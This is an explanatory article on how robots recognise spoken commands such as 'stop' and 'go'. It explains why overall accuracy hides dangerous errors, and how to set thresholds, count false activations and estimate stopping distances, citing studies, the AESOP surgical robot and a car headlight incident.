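# Testing Speech Command Recognition for Robots: Which Errors Matter and How to Find Them

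## How does a robot turn a spoken word into an action?

Speech command recognition turns a spoken word such as "stop", "go" or "left" into an instruction for a machine. Some household robots, wheelchair-mounted arms and laboratory robot arms take commands this way, often because the user has no hand free or cannot work a joystick. Software called a command recogniser matches the sound to one of the commands the robot can carry out. It can fail to respond to a command (a missed command), respond when nobody gave one (a false activation), or mistake one command for another (a substitution). On a machine that moves, some of these errors can be much more serious than others.

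Many command recognisers use keyword spotting, which detects a small fixed set of words in a continuous stream of sound. Work on it began in the late 1980s with statistical models of the keyword and of everything else. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) dates the current approach, in which a neural network scores the words directly, to 2014. Automatic speech recognition is the broader task of transcribing free speech into text. People use the two terms loosely. For example, a beginner's tutorial from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, uses "automatic speech recognition" for a network that can distinguish only ten words.

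### From sound to scores

Suppose someone says "stop" to a moving robot. The microphone turns the sound into a varying voltage, and a converter measures that voltage 16,000 times a second (16 kHz). This preserves frequencies up to 8 kHz, including much of the hiss of the "s" in "stop". The rate is nearly standard. Apple reported it in 2017 for the "Hey Siri" detector in its phones. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) uses it for a public collection of short recordings of command words, and *A Mobile Manipulation System for One-Shot Teaching of Complex Tasks in Homes* (Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a 100 kg household robot with two arms.

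Nothing in the stream of numbers marks where a word begins, so the software uses a sliding window: it keeps roughly the last second of sound, analyses it, moves forward a little and analyses again. On the household robot, the window was 1,300 milliseconds (ms) long and the network ran every 32 ms, so a word lasting half a second would lie wholly inside about 25 successive windows. If the windows did not overlap, a word could be split between two of them. López-Espejo and colleagues give the example of "right", where each window holds part of the word, neither part scores high enough, and the software misses the command.

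Raw samples are a poor input for a small network, so the next step turns each window into a mel spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and pitch along the other. The software cuts the window into short frames (30 ms on the household robot) and computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It then adds up the energies in bands that roughly follow human hearing, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and takes the logarithm of each total. In this picture, "stop" appears as a patch of high-pitched noise for the "s", a brief gap and a burst for the "t", a few strong horizontal bars for the vowel, and another gap where the lips close. With 40 bands and a frame every 10 ms, one second shrinks from 16,000 numbers to 4,000. López-Espejo and colleagues found between 20 and 128 bands in published systems. The household robot also applied a transform that makes the numbers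 less dependent on one another, a step that older statistical models needed but that neural networks do as well or better without.

The picture goes into a neural network, which returns one score for each class of sound on its list. Written out, the score for class *n* is

*yₙ* = P(*Cₙ* | **X**), with *y₁* + *y₂* + … + *y_N* = 1,

where **X** is the spectrogram and *Cₙ* is the class. Training consists of showing the network many labelled recordings and adjusting its weights until the right class gets the high score. The networks are small because they run all the time, often on a battery. The household robot's had three convolutional layers, which look for local patterns anywhere in the picture. Apple's first-stage detector had five layers of 32 units.

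Because the scores must add up to one, a list that held only commands would force even a cough to be scored as some mix of "stop", "go", "left" and the other commands. Designers therefore add classes that stand for "do nothing". Warden's standard set-up has ten command words, including "stop", "go", "left" and "right", plus the labels "unknown word" and "silence". "Unknown word" covers speech that is not a command, including some words, such as "tree", that Warden chose because they sound like words the network has to detect. "Silence" means that no one is speaking, and its examples are clips of background noise, such as running water or machinery. López-Espejo and colleagues give an example with four classes: "right", "left", other speech, and silence or noise. A recording of "left" scores 0.8 for "left", and the remaining 0.2 is spread over the other three classes.

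A score of 0.8 for "left" does not reliably mean an 80% chance that the person said "left". López-Espejo and colleagues note that networks that recognize separate words tend to put nearly all of the score on one class. According to Apple, the raw scores also reflect how often each sound occurred in the training recordings, which may have little to do with how often it occurs in use. Apple corrects for this before using the scores. The network learns the "unknown" class from examples, so it can still mistake a word unlike any of them for a command.

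### From scores to a motion

Smoothing combines the scores of successive windows, usually with a moving average, before the robot acts on them. Without it, the robot would move erratically, because scores fluctuate as a word enters and leaves the window, and one window in the middle of a sentence may happen to resemble "stop". If "stop" scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 in three successive windows, the average is only 0.37, whereas scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.77.

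The household robot of 2019, an early example, used a simpler rule. It accepted a word only after at least three detections, each with a probability of 0.5 or more. With a window every 32 ms, the third detection could come no sooner than 64 ms after the first. A robot rolling at half a metre a second covers about 3 cm in that time, but it would cover at least 30 cm if the rule required 20 detections. The first and third of three consecutive windows share about 95% of their sound, so the detections are not independent. This kind of smoothing removes brief, isolated detections, but a noise that closely resembles "stop" will keep resembling it in successive windows and be accepted.

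The system then compares the smoothed score with a threshold and acts on the word only if the score reaches it. Raising the threshold reduces false activations but increases missed commands. The threshold can change during use. Apple's detector has a normal threshold and a lower one, and when a score falls between them, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, on the assumption that the person will repeat a phrase that failed. López-Espejo and colleagues describe an in-vehicle recogniser that adjusts its threshold as the vehicle's speed and direction change.

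After each detection, the system also blocks further ones for a short period, because overlapping windows can detect a single spoken word several times. A second detection of "stop" does no harm, since the robot is already stopping, but a second detection of "left" might make it turn again.

The recognizer outputs a label, but the controller, the software that drives the motors, needs a speed and an angle. Someone has to define in advance what each label means, for example that "left" is a quarter turn at low speed and "stop" is a target speed of zero. Many research robots send the label over ROS 2, open-source software that passes messages between a robot's programs on named channels called topics. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a robot arm that solves a block puzzle and takes three Korean commands this way: one starts the assembly, one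 retries a failed step and one ("meomchwo", stop) halts all motion.

Below that level, the controller runs in a fast loop. On the household robot, the lowest layer ran 200 times a second and stopped the robot if a command would have made it collide with itself or lose its balance. When "stop" reaches such a loop, the motors slow the robot, and brakes, if it has them, hold it in place. How far the robot travels before stopping depends on its speed and load as well as on the software. The *Soma Cube* paper calls its spoken command an emergency stop, but machine-safety standards require a different kind of emergency stop, usually a button wired to the machine's stop circuit.

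Engineers record a recogniser's results in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each spoken word was recognised as each possible word. The example below uses invented counts for a recogniser with two commands and 100 recordings of each kind.

| Spoken | Recognised as "stop" | Recognised as "go" | Unknown | Silence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "stop" | 90 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| "go" | 1 | 88 | 9 | 2 |
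| Other words | 1 | 4 | 94 | 1 |
| No speech | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 |

The top row shows 90 correct stops, two substitutions that would make the robot move instead of stop, and eight missed commands. The six false activations are in the "stop" and "go" columns of the two lower rows, and five of them would set the robot moving. Some cells hardly matter. If the recogniser mistakes a non-command word for silence, the robot does nothing, as it should.

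Such counts apply only to the sound that produced them. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) partly describes that sound. It is the power of the speech relative to the power of the noise, expressed in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise.

### Three designs

The chain from microphone to controller can sit in a robot in different ways, and the choice decides what "stop" has to pass through.

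Phones and smart speakers commonly wait for a wake word, a word or phrase that makes the device start listening for a command. Warden explains that sending all sound to a server all the time would be expensive and bad for privacy, so a small detector runs on the device and the heavier recognition starts only after the wake word. The household robot also waited for a wake word but didn't use a server. It then had 2,500 ms to detect the name of an object or a place, such as "mug" or "fridge", typically in answer to a question it had just asked.

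A wake phrase is longer than a single command, and the detector can use its structure. One method that López-Espejo and colleagues describe takes the best smoothed score of each part of the phrase and forms their geometric mean. If "hey" scores 0.9 and the robot's name 0.1, the result is 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5, so one good half cannot carry the other. Apple's detector works with pieces smaller than words, and adds up scores along the expected order of sounds:

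*F*(*i*, *t*) = max{*s*(*i*) + *F*(*i*, *t*−1), *m*(*i*−1) + *F*(*i*−1, *t*−1)} + *q*(*i*, *t*).

Here *q*(*i*, *t*) is the logarithm of the network's score for the *i*-th sound of the phrase at time *t*, *s* is the penalty for staying on the same sound, *m* is the penalty for moving on to the next, and *F* is the running total for the best route so far. The total peaks just after the whole phrase has been spoken. On the iPhone, a larger network then checks the detection, and the server can still cancel it if the main recogniser transcribes the phrase as something like "Hey Seriously". According to a later account from Apple, the iOS 17 system still pairs a low-power detector with a larger checker, and also analyses the whole utterance. This design suits a request for the weather, but a person who wants to halt a robot arm must first say the wake phrase, and the recogniser may miss it.

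An always-on keyword spotter needs no wake word and listens for every command all the time. "Stop" then takes the short route described above, from window to score to controller. The drawback is a greater risk of false triggers. Most of what such a device picks up is noise or talk meant for someone else, as Warden points out, and "go" and "stop" come up in ordinary talk far more often than "Hey Siri" does. Sorting ready-cut clips is different enough from detecting words in continuous sound that MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, a list of standard tests for machine-learning systems, treats "keyword spotting" on recorded commands and "streaming wakeword" as separate tasks.

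The remaining design transcribes speech and uses a language model to interpret the text, so people can phrase requests as they like. *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025) uses Google's speech recognition to produce the text and ChatGPT to turn it into a short reply in a prescribed form. A script splits the reply into words. If the first is "move", the robot drives forward or back; if it is "rotate", the robot turns. If the reply has any other form, the script cannot send a command. The transcription, the model and the script must therefore all handle a spoken "stop" correctly, and each adds delay.

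A robot can match transcribed speech to a command without a language model. The *Soma Cube* robot sends one-second pieces of sound to Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and compares the text with its three fixed commands. It accepts a match when the confidence is above 0.9 and the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other, is at most two. This limit allows for small transcription errors, but it could also let through wrong words if the commands were short English ones. For example, "step", "shop" and "top" are each one change away from "stop".

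Recent systems often combine these designs, and those that do tend to handle "stop" separately from other commands. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), a transcript reaches the robot arm's planner only if it ends with the word "execute". "Stop" works without "execute" and stays in force until the person says "okay". *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a robot that people steer with muscle signals. Whisper transcribes their speech, keywords in the transcript switch the gesture control on and off, and a language model only answers questions about the interface.

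*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) combines nearly all of these pieces in one wheelchair-mounted arm. The wake phrase "Hey Rudi" opens a connection to a language model that processes the audio directly, without a transcript, and returns a request in a fixed format. Before the arm moves, a separate program checks the request, including whether the target is named and in view and whether speed and reach stay within limits. The system responds to "Bring that" with a question because the command names no object. "Stop" and "pause" bypass all these steps. A small, always-on detector on the device recognizes those two words and signals the arm's controller directly, without a network connection or language model.

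## Why is an accuracy figure not enough for a robot that obeys speech?

Suppose an engineer tests two command recognisers on the same 1,000 clips, 100 for each of ten commands. Both get 950 right, so both are 95% accurate. Recogniser A's 50 errors are all missed commands, five for each word. Recogniser B mistakes "stop" for "go" 20 times. Its other 30 errors are harmless because they are missed commands, such as "left", that leave a stationary robot standing still.

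| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Stop" recognised correctly | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| "Stop" missed | 5 | 0 |
| "Stop" taken for "go" | 0 | 20 |
| Other nine commands recognised correctly | 855 of 900 | 870 of 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |

With A, a person who says "stop" to a moving robot has a 5% chance of getting no response, in which case they can repeat it. With B, the robot has a 20% chance of taking the word as an order to move. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of clips, so an error that sends a robot towards someone counts the same as one that leaves it idle.

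The accuracy figure also depends on how often each word occurs in the test. In daily use, "stop" might be only one command in a hundred. With that mix, B's accuracy rises to about 96.5%, while A's stays at 95%, so a company that measured accuracy in ordinary use would prefer B, the more dangerous of the two. Every clip also contains a command, so the test cannot measure how often either recogniser would produce a false activation, such as setting the robot moving while two people chat beside it.

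Those numbers are invented, but real errors also cluster on particular words. AESOP, a robotic arm introduced in the 1990s, holds the camera during keyhole surgery and moves it when the surgeon speaks. *Effect of voice training for reducing misrecognition with use of AESOP3000* (Ishikawa, Mikoshiba and colleagues, 2010) measured how often it misrecognised each of seven commands. The rate was 25.1% for "left", 23.9% for "back" and only 4.3% for "right". The plain average of the seven is about 15%, so a surgeon who knew only the average would not expect one "left" in four to be misrecognised. After the surgeons changed how they pronounced the commands when recording them for the system, the rate for "left" fell to 13.1%, while the rate for "in" fell only from 9.4% to 8.0%. Even a rate for a single word doesn't show whether the camera stayed still or moved the wrong way after an error.

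*Scenario-Based Programming of Voice-Controlled Medical Robotic Systems* describes a robot that recognised every simple command correctly. Nearly all its errors were in numbers, where it confused "seventeen" with "seventy" and "eight" with "eighty". The second mix-up occurred before the word "degrees", where it makes a rotation ten times too large or too small. An accuracy figure counts that as one error, the same as a command the robot ignored.

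### What builders report

*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (December 2025) studies a robot arm that acts on a request only after the word "execute". The paper is more open than many because it gives a result for each sentence and speaker. Three people each spoke 30 commands, ranging from "stop" to long instructions for picking up and placing objects. They scored 0.998, 0.988 and 0.952, averaging 0.979. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.919 to 1.000 and reports that the system detected "stop" reliably in all trials.

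The interval rests on three numbers, one per speaker:

0.979 ± 4.30 × 0.0242 / √3 = 0.979 ± 0.060.

Here 0.0242 is the standard deviation of the three scores, and 4.30 is the standard multiplier for a sample of three. The upper end comes to 1.039, which the paper caps at 1 because accuracy cannot be higher. The interval describes average performance over a list of almost all long instructions, so it does not give the chance that "stop" works.

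In the recognition test, "all trials" includes only three of "stop", because each of the three speakers said the word once. Recogniser B, which gets one "stop" in five wrong, would get all three right about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

The accuracy figure also appears to count correct words rather than correct commands, since the results table scores a twelve-word sentence out of 12. If so, at least ten of the 90 spoken commands contained a wrong word, and no more than 89% were recognised without error. How much an error matters depends on the word. For two of the three speakers, the system missed one word in an instruction to pick up a small screw and hand it over "on the right side". The arm would probably still do as they asked if the missed word was "the", but it might reach towards the wrong side if the word was "right".

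The study did not test the system on conversation not meant for the arm. This is a serious gap, because "okay" releases the arm after a voice stop, and a person standing next to a halted machine could easily say "okay" to a colleague. The speakers' three successful trials of "okay" show that the word works when someone intends it, but not how often the arm would restart by accident.

Recognition accuracy also doesn't measure delay. In the paper's separate timing measurements, the moving arm took 1.41 seconds on average to respond to a spoken "stop". A gripper travelling at 25 cm a second would cover about 35 cm in that time, so the arm could stop too late even if the command was recognised correctly.

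Version 1.3 of MLPerf Tiny, the MLCommons test suite for very low-power devices, sets a quality target of 90% accuracy for keyword spotting. According to *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), the suite measures accuracy, latency (the delay before a result) and energy use. It is meant for comparing devices, and the target prevents anyone from winning with a network that is fast but too inaccurate to be useful. The target was not designed to define an acceptable error rate for a machine that moves. If the test clips were spread evenly over the ten command words and two "do nothing" labels of Warden's standard set-up, a recogniser that got every "stop" wrong and everything else right would score 91.7% and pass.

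The suite's streaming wake-word task is closer to what a robot needs, since it uses continuous sound and sets separate limits of eight false activations and eight misses. Neither limit covers substitutions, because a wake-word detector has only one phrase to find.

Researchers who work with speaking robots know that published figures are too optimistic. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* (Förster, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) reports on a two-part workshop in 2022 that asked applicants for their most memorable failure with a speech interface. The organisers thought that the literature was skewed towards success and that documented failures were "exceedingly rare". In most studies of failure, the experimenters plan the error and stage it at a chosen moment.

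The failures participants brought were ordinary. Speech recognisers considered for a vineyard robot had trouble with "grape", "bunch" and "branch", words that anyone working there would use constantly. A hospital reception robot, tested with students in a laboratory, misrecognised a request for directions to the exit as one for directions to Netflix.

A robot in a library gave a visitor directions, asked if they were clear, and misheard "yes thanks" as "no thanks". It then repeated the directions. The recogniser was only part of the cause. Because it had trouble telling "yes" from "no", the designers had added "no thanks" to a list of phrases that decline an offer. They did this for a different situation, but the robot applied the list here too. A test on separate clips could have shown that the recogniser had trouble telling "yes" from "no", but not how the robot would act as a result.

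Workshop participants also tried and failed to devise a single test scenario that would expose most of these failures. They blamed the lack of an agreed classification of failures. One suggestion was to write a test plan for each task, specifying the users, the setting, the robot's job and the errors to be investigated. Another was to have at least two benchmarks, one for low-risk conversations, such as those with a shop assistant, and one for high-risk work, such as helping a person remove radioactive material from a disused nuclear site. The group did not decide where the boundary between low and high risk should be.

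### Harm in practice

AESOP is a voice-controlled machine with a long record of use on people. The US regulator cleared a version with voice control in May 1996, according to Innolitics' copy of its file, *AESOP SYSTEM AND ACCESSORIES*. The recogniser was speaker-dependent, meaning it worked from recordings of the individual surgeon's voice.

Kraft, Jäger and colleagues ran a randomised study with 240 patients, half with gallstones and half with a hernia, reported in *The AESOP robot system in laparoscopic surgery*. The surgeons could use the robot in 94% of cases. Operations took significantly longer than with a human assistant holding the camera, and the surgeon needed more commands and manual corrections. Kraft and colleagues say the surgeon has to weigh the lost comfort and time against the saving in staff. *User interfaces for actuated scope maneuvering in surgical systems*, a review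 of ways to control such cameras, also identifies delay from repeated commands as the drawback of voice control.

A general web search found no documented injury caused by a robot misrecognizing a spoken command. The search did not cover incident databases systematically or voice-controlled wheelchairs at all, so it is only weak evidence that such injuries are rare. Wheelchairs need a proper search because they carry the person giving the commands.

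The robot injuries that came up had other causes. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) records a humanoid that malfunctioned and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. In OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), the robot kicked the man whose movements it was copying.

Existing records might not reveal a speech error even if one had caused an injury. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that investigators in Washington State look for robot injuries by searching worker-injury data for keywords. That search would find a report containing "struck by robot arm", but those words wouldn't show that the robot had mistaken "stop" for "go". Surgical data has the same problem. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), which is listed in the AI Incident Database, examined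 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, but a misheard command could appear in those reports only if someone had noticed it and written it down.

The World Economic Forum (2022) argues that accident investigators need to establish which information a robot acted on, and names an unrecognised voice command as one possible cause of an accident. In one of its examples, which involves no movement, a care robot fails to register a distress call from a frail person who has fallen.

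The closest documented case concerns a car. In February 2026, Global Times reported that a driver asked a Lynk & Co vehicle to "turn off the reading light" and the headlights went out as well. According to CarNewsChina's *Car crashes after voice command kills headlights* (2026), this happened at night on a highway, and the driver repeatedly asked for the lights back but was told the operation could not be completed. The car hit a guardrail. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported no injuries. The Drive's *Driver crashes after unintentionally disabling headlights with a voice command* notes that the evidence is unusually good because dashcam footage exists and the manufacturer acknowledged the fault.

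These accounts do not establish whether the system misheard the words or heard them correctly and chose the wrong lights, but the effect on the driver was the same. The error would have been a nuisance in a parked car but was dangerous on the road, and the failure of the repeated requests made it worse. The manufacturer has since changed the system so that, while the car is moving, the driver can switch off the headlights only by hand.

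### When a usability test may be enough

Elaborate testing may be unnecessary for a small robot that moves slowly, weighs little and cannot press hard on anything. If it mishears "stop", it bumps gently into a shoe. Its builder mainly needs to know whether people can get it to do what they want without becoming annoyed. A usability test is enough to find that out, with some typical users carrying out ordinary tasks while an observer counts failures and repeats.

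Some evidence suggests that people tolerate errors when little is at stake. Förster and colleagues summarise early experiments with a pick-and-place robot, in which users accepted mistakes as long as the robot reacted quickly and let them correct it. They also describe a study in which participants preferred a robot with deliberately faulty behaviour to one that made no mistakes. For such a low-stakes robot, collecting hundreds of recordings of "stop" would be a poor use of a small team's time.

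Whether the argument holds depends more on the robot than on the recogniser. Speed and mass are the first things to consider, because kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. A 2 kg robot moving at 0.2 metres a second carries 0.04 joules. The 100 kg household robot described earlier would carry 12.5 joules at half a metre a second, about 300 times as much. But even a slow arm can crush a hand against a table if its motors are strong, so the builder also needs to know how hard the robot can push before it stops.

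What the robot touches or holds matters too. Even a light arm can hurt someone if it is carrying hot soup, and AESOP moves a camera inside a patient. *The recent chess robot incident should never have happened*, a comment by the robot maker Universal Robots on an accident involving a child, argues that a risk assessment would have led to a soft gripper instead of one with hard edges, and to sensors that allowed the robot to move only when nobody was near.

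The builder should also ask who is within reach and whether they can get out of the way. A visitor can step back from a slow robot, but a person strapped into a wheelchair with a robot arm mounted on it may not be able to. It also matters whether the robot can be stopped without speech, for example with a button the user is able to press. Some commands do harm without contact force, as the headlights did, so the builder has to check everything that speech can switch on or off.

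A usability test is probably enough if all these facts are favourable in the worst state the robot can reach, not just in the demonstration. Whether it is enough can change even if the recogniser stays the same, for instance when someone fits a metal gripper or raises the speed limit.

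## Which recognition errors matter most?

For a robot that can hurt someone, the most serious errors are usually a "stop" that fails or takes effect too late while the robot is moving, and a "go" that nobody intended while it is next to a person. Missed commands, false activations and substitutions make up half the list of errors, and the other half can occur even when the software labels every word correctly.

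| Error | Example on a robot | Would a test on separate clips reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed command | Someone says "stop" to a wheelchair rolling towards a step, and it keeps rolling | Yes |
| False activation | A cough resembles "go" closely enough to start a robot arm | Only if the clips include such sounds |
| Substitution | The user says "left" and the wheelchair turns right | Yes |
| Late recognition | The arm obeys "stop", but only after it has knocked over the cup | Only if the test also times the response |
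| Obeying a bystander | A visitor says "go" to a child, and the robot drives off | No |
| Losing context | Someone says "don't go", and the robot goes | No |

Keyword spotting detects words without their context. The network in the "left" and "right" example from López-Espejo and colleagues has no class for a negated command. When someone says "don't go", the "go" scores high and the robot sets off. A test on clips would count this as a success, because the person did say "go". When someone says "don't stop", the robot stops, which is usually less serious.

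Bystanders cause a similar problem. Xiao and Cossovich point out that the microphone on a wheelchair-mounted arm picks up a caregiver's speech as easily as the user's. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* that voice systems have become much better at recognising words than at deciding whether to act on them. They note that even a perfect recogniser cannot tell whether a command was meant for the machine. How much this matters depends on the word. Most robots should obey "stop" from anyone, including a stranger who sees the danger first, but there is rarely a good reason to obey a stranger's "go". False activations can also be deliberate, because people can craft sounds that deceive a recogniser, including some that humans cannot hear.

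### The same error in different states

The harm caused by a recognition error depends on what the robot is doing. Wrongly detecting "stop" has no effect on a robot that is already at rest, and in an empty corridor it delays the robot by a few seconds. If the robot is lifting a patient out of bed, the same error could leave the person hanging halfway, and if it is holding a pan over a flame, the food burns. Missing a "go" command is normally a nuisance, but it can be dangerous for someone whose wheelchair has stopped in the middle of a road.

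Stopping some machines can itself be dangerous. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain that a walking humanoid falls over without power, so the conventional assumption that a machine is safe once its power is off doesn't hold. The robot has to keep its balance as it stops, and too abrupt a halt can topple it. If the order comes while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. Their humanoid came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials in which they cut its communication link. Twelve successes on one robot show that a controlled stop is possible, but a false "stop" still poses some risk, particularly if the robot is carrying something.

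A builder therefore needs to estimate how serious each error would be in each state the robot can be in. For a simple robot, the states "moving near people", "holding a load" and "at rest" might be enough.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

These estimates can be used to set the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that someone gave the command. If the robot acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false), where C(false) is the cost of acting on a command that nobody gave. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C(missed), where C(missed) is the cost of ignoring a real command. Acting is cheaper when

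*p* × C(missed) > (1 − *p*) × C(false),

which rearranges to

*p* > C(false) / (C(false) + C(missed)).

The threshold depends only on how much worse one error is than the other, so nobody has to put a price on an injury. If missing a "stop" is 100 times as bad as stopping for no reason, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 100), and the robot should stop whenever the chance that someone said "stop" exceeds about 1%. If a wrong start is 20 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for "go" is 20 / (20 + 1), or about 95%. A single threshold for all commands would be far off for "stop", "go" or both.

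The ratios are guesses, but the thresholds are fairly insensitive to them. If a wrong start is only ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for "go" falls to 91%, and if it is 40 times as bad, the threshold rises to 98%. A change in the robot's state can matter more. For the robot lifting a patient, a false "stop" might be as bad as a missed one. The formula then gives a threshold of 50% for "stop" instead of 1%, so the robot should not halt when there is only a small chance that someone said "stop".

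The calculation assumes that the robot must either act or do nothing. Often it can also ask, for example, "Did you say go?" Latif and colleagues work out when acting is better than asking, by adapting a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow devised for classifiers that may decline to answer. In their formula, the robot should act only if

*p* ≥ 1 − *κ* / (*G* + *C*),

where *κ* is the trouble of answering the question, *G* is the benefit of a correct action and *C* is the cost of a wrong one. This assumes that the answer settles the matter. If a correct start is worth 1, a wrong one costs 20 and a question costs 0.3, the robot should start without asking only above about 98.6%. Asking makes little sense for "stop", because the robot would keep moving while it waited for an answer. It can stop first and ask afterwards.

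The probability in these formulas also depends on more than whether the recogniser got the word right. For "go", the speaker must also have been addressing the robot and be someone it should obey. Latif and colleagues show how quickly these doubts add up. If each of the three conditions is 95% likely and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.95³, or about 86%, which is well below the 95% needed for "go".

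### When a score is not a probability

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 95% of the windows that score 0.95 for "go" contain the command. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated, and overconfidence causes problems with both high and low scores.

A network might give "go" a score of 0.99 in cases where it is right only 80% of the time. All of these detections pass the 95% threshold, so the robot acts on them and makes 20 wrong starts in every 100. If each wrong start carries a penalty of 20 and each missed command a penalty of 1, the wrong starts add up to 400. Ignoring all 100 detections would miss 80 real commands, for a total penalty of 80, a fifth as much.

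For "stop", scores that are too low are the dangerous errors. Suppose noise partly masks the word and the true chance that someone said it is 5%. The robot should stop, because 5% is above the 1% threshold. But an overconfident network may give nearly all of the score to "noise" and only 0.001 to "stop", which is below the threshold, so the robot keeps moving.

Scores that are calibrated on a test can also be wrong in use, because the mix of sounds differs. Warden says that a realistic measure would weight silence and non-command words by how often they occur in the application. His standard test instead gives each of its 12 categories an equal share, about 8.3%. Suppose a test has equal numbers of "go" clips and other clips, and 95% of the clips that score 0.95 for "go" do contain it, which is 19 correct detections for each wrong one. In use, the recogniser might analyse 1,000 windows without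 "go" for each window that contains it. If the other sounds are just as likely to reach that score as they were in the test, there will be 19 correct detections for every 1,000 wrong ones, so a score of 0.95 will mean a probability of about 1.9% that the word was "go".

Engineers can correct for this by collecting sound from the place where the robot will work, grouping the detections by score, and checking what share of each group was real. A threshold of 1% is hard to check this way because the check depends on rare cases with very low scores.

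### The trade-off between misses and false activations

Another way is to measure the errors at each threshold. Tang and Lin (2017) use the standard method in *Deep Residual Learning for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*. They move the threshold from 0 to 1 and, at each setting, record the share of commands that the network misses and the share of other clips that it wrongly accepts. The two rates, plotted against each other, form a curve. Changing the threshold only selects a different point on that curve, so moving the whole curve closer to zero requires a better recogniser or better sound.

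The table below uses invented rates for a recogniser with uncalibrated scores. It assumes people give the command twice an hour. A false stop or a missed start has a weight of 1, a missed stop has a weight of 100 and a wrong start has a weight of 20.

| Threshold | Commands missed | False activations per hour | Hourly cost if the command is "stop" | Hourly cost if the command is "go" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
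| 0.1 | 1% | 40 | 42.0 | 800.0 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 6 | 16.0 | 120.1 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 0.5 | 30.5 | 10.3 |

For "stop", 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds. This is consistent with the 1% rule because a raw score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance that the detection is real. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 0.2 more real stops an hour and adds 5.5 false ones, so 3.5% of the extra detections are real, which is above the 1% needed to justify the interruptions. Lowering it again to 0.1 catches only 0.08 more real stops an hour and adds 34 false ones, so only about 0.2% of those extra detections are real.

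For "go", 0.9 is the best threshold in the table, but it still produces a wrong start every two hours. None of the thresholds makes this recogniser fit to start a machine near people, so the builder would need a better recogniser or another check before the robot moves.

Each command needs its own curve. Tang and Lin average their curves over all the keywords, which is reasonable for comparing networks but can hide a poor curve for "stop". Their accuracy figures are also limited because they count the network's most likely answer for every clip, however uncertain, whereas a robot can ignore a doubtful word.

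The effects of different errors are less separate than they appear in the table. Forty false stops an hour may be more than 40 times as bad as one, because the user is likely to switch the voice stop off, and then it will miss every command.

### Why false activations are counted per hour

If the recogniser sorts sound into one-second clips, a false-activation rate of 2% would make the robot act 72 times in an hour of continuous speech that contains no commands (2% of 3,600 clips), or more than once a minute. A missed-command rate is a share of the commands people give, and there may be only a few of those in an hour. False activations can happen whenever the microphone is on, so a rate per hour describes them better.

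Overlapping windows make the percentage even more misleading. Saidutta, Srinivasa and colleagues (2023), in *To Wake-Up or Not to Wake-Up*, consider a system that analyses a one-second window every 0.1 seconds. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour. Smoothing the system's output and blocking repeated detections would keep the robot's wrong movements below 1,800, but how far below depends on the settings, so engineers have to count false activations on continuous sound.

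Accuracy is a poor guide to how often a network mistakes other sounds for commands, as tests by Saidutta and colleagues show. One network was 96.7% accurate with ten command words, yet it mistook 2.15% of non-command clips for commands. At one non-command clip a second, that is about 77 false activations an hour. The same type of network with 35 command words was 95.4% accurate, but its false-activation rate was 6.04%, or about 217 an hour. On speech and noise from a collection not used in training, the false-activation rates rose to 4.22% and 8.86%.

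The researchers then changed the networks to judge first whether a sound was speech, then whether the speech resembled a command, and finally which command it was. In their smallest ten-word network of one type, this cut false activations from 4.10% to 1.41% but also lowered accuracy from 93.42% to 93.22%.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

A correct "stop" still takes time. Suppose an arm is moving at 0.25 metres a second and the word lasts 0.4 seconds. In the VoiceGuard prototype, the arm came to rest a median of 0.21 seconds after the end of the word. With that reaction time, the distance from the start of the word is

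0.25 × (0.4 + 0.21) = 0.15 m,

or about 15 cm. This slightly overstates the distance, because the arm slows down during the last part of the 0.21 seconds. On the other hand, the median is not a limit, and half the stops took at least that long. The sum also shows how to choose a speed. If the arm may come within 10 cm of someone's face, it should move at no more than about 0.16 metres a second there, even if recognition never fails.

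The person also needs time to notice the danger and speak. In *OpenZilo* (2026), a study of a smart ring for controlling robots, ten participants stopped a robot by voice on cue. The median time from the cue to standstill was 2.18 seconds, in which an arm moving at 0.25 metres a second would travel about 55 cm. A missed command lengthens the delay. If the first "stop" fails and the user waits a second before repeating it, the arm moves for about two seconds from the start of the first word and travels 50 cm at the same speed.

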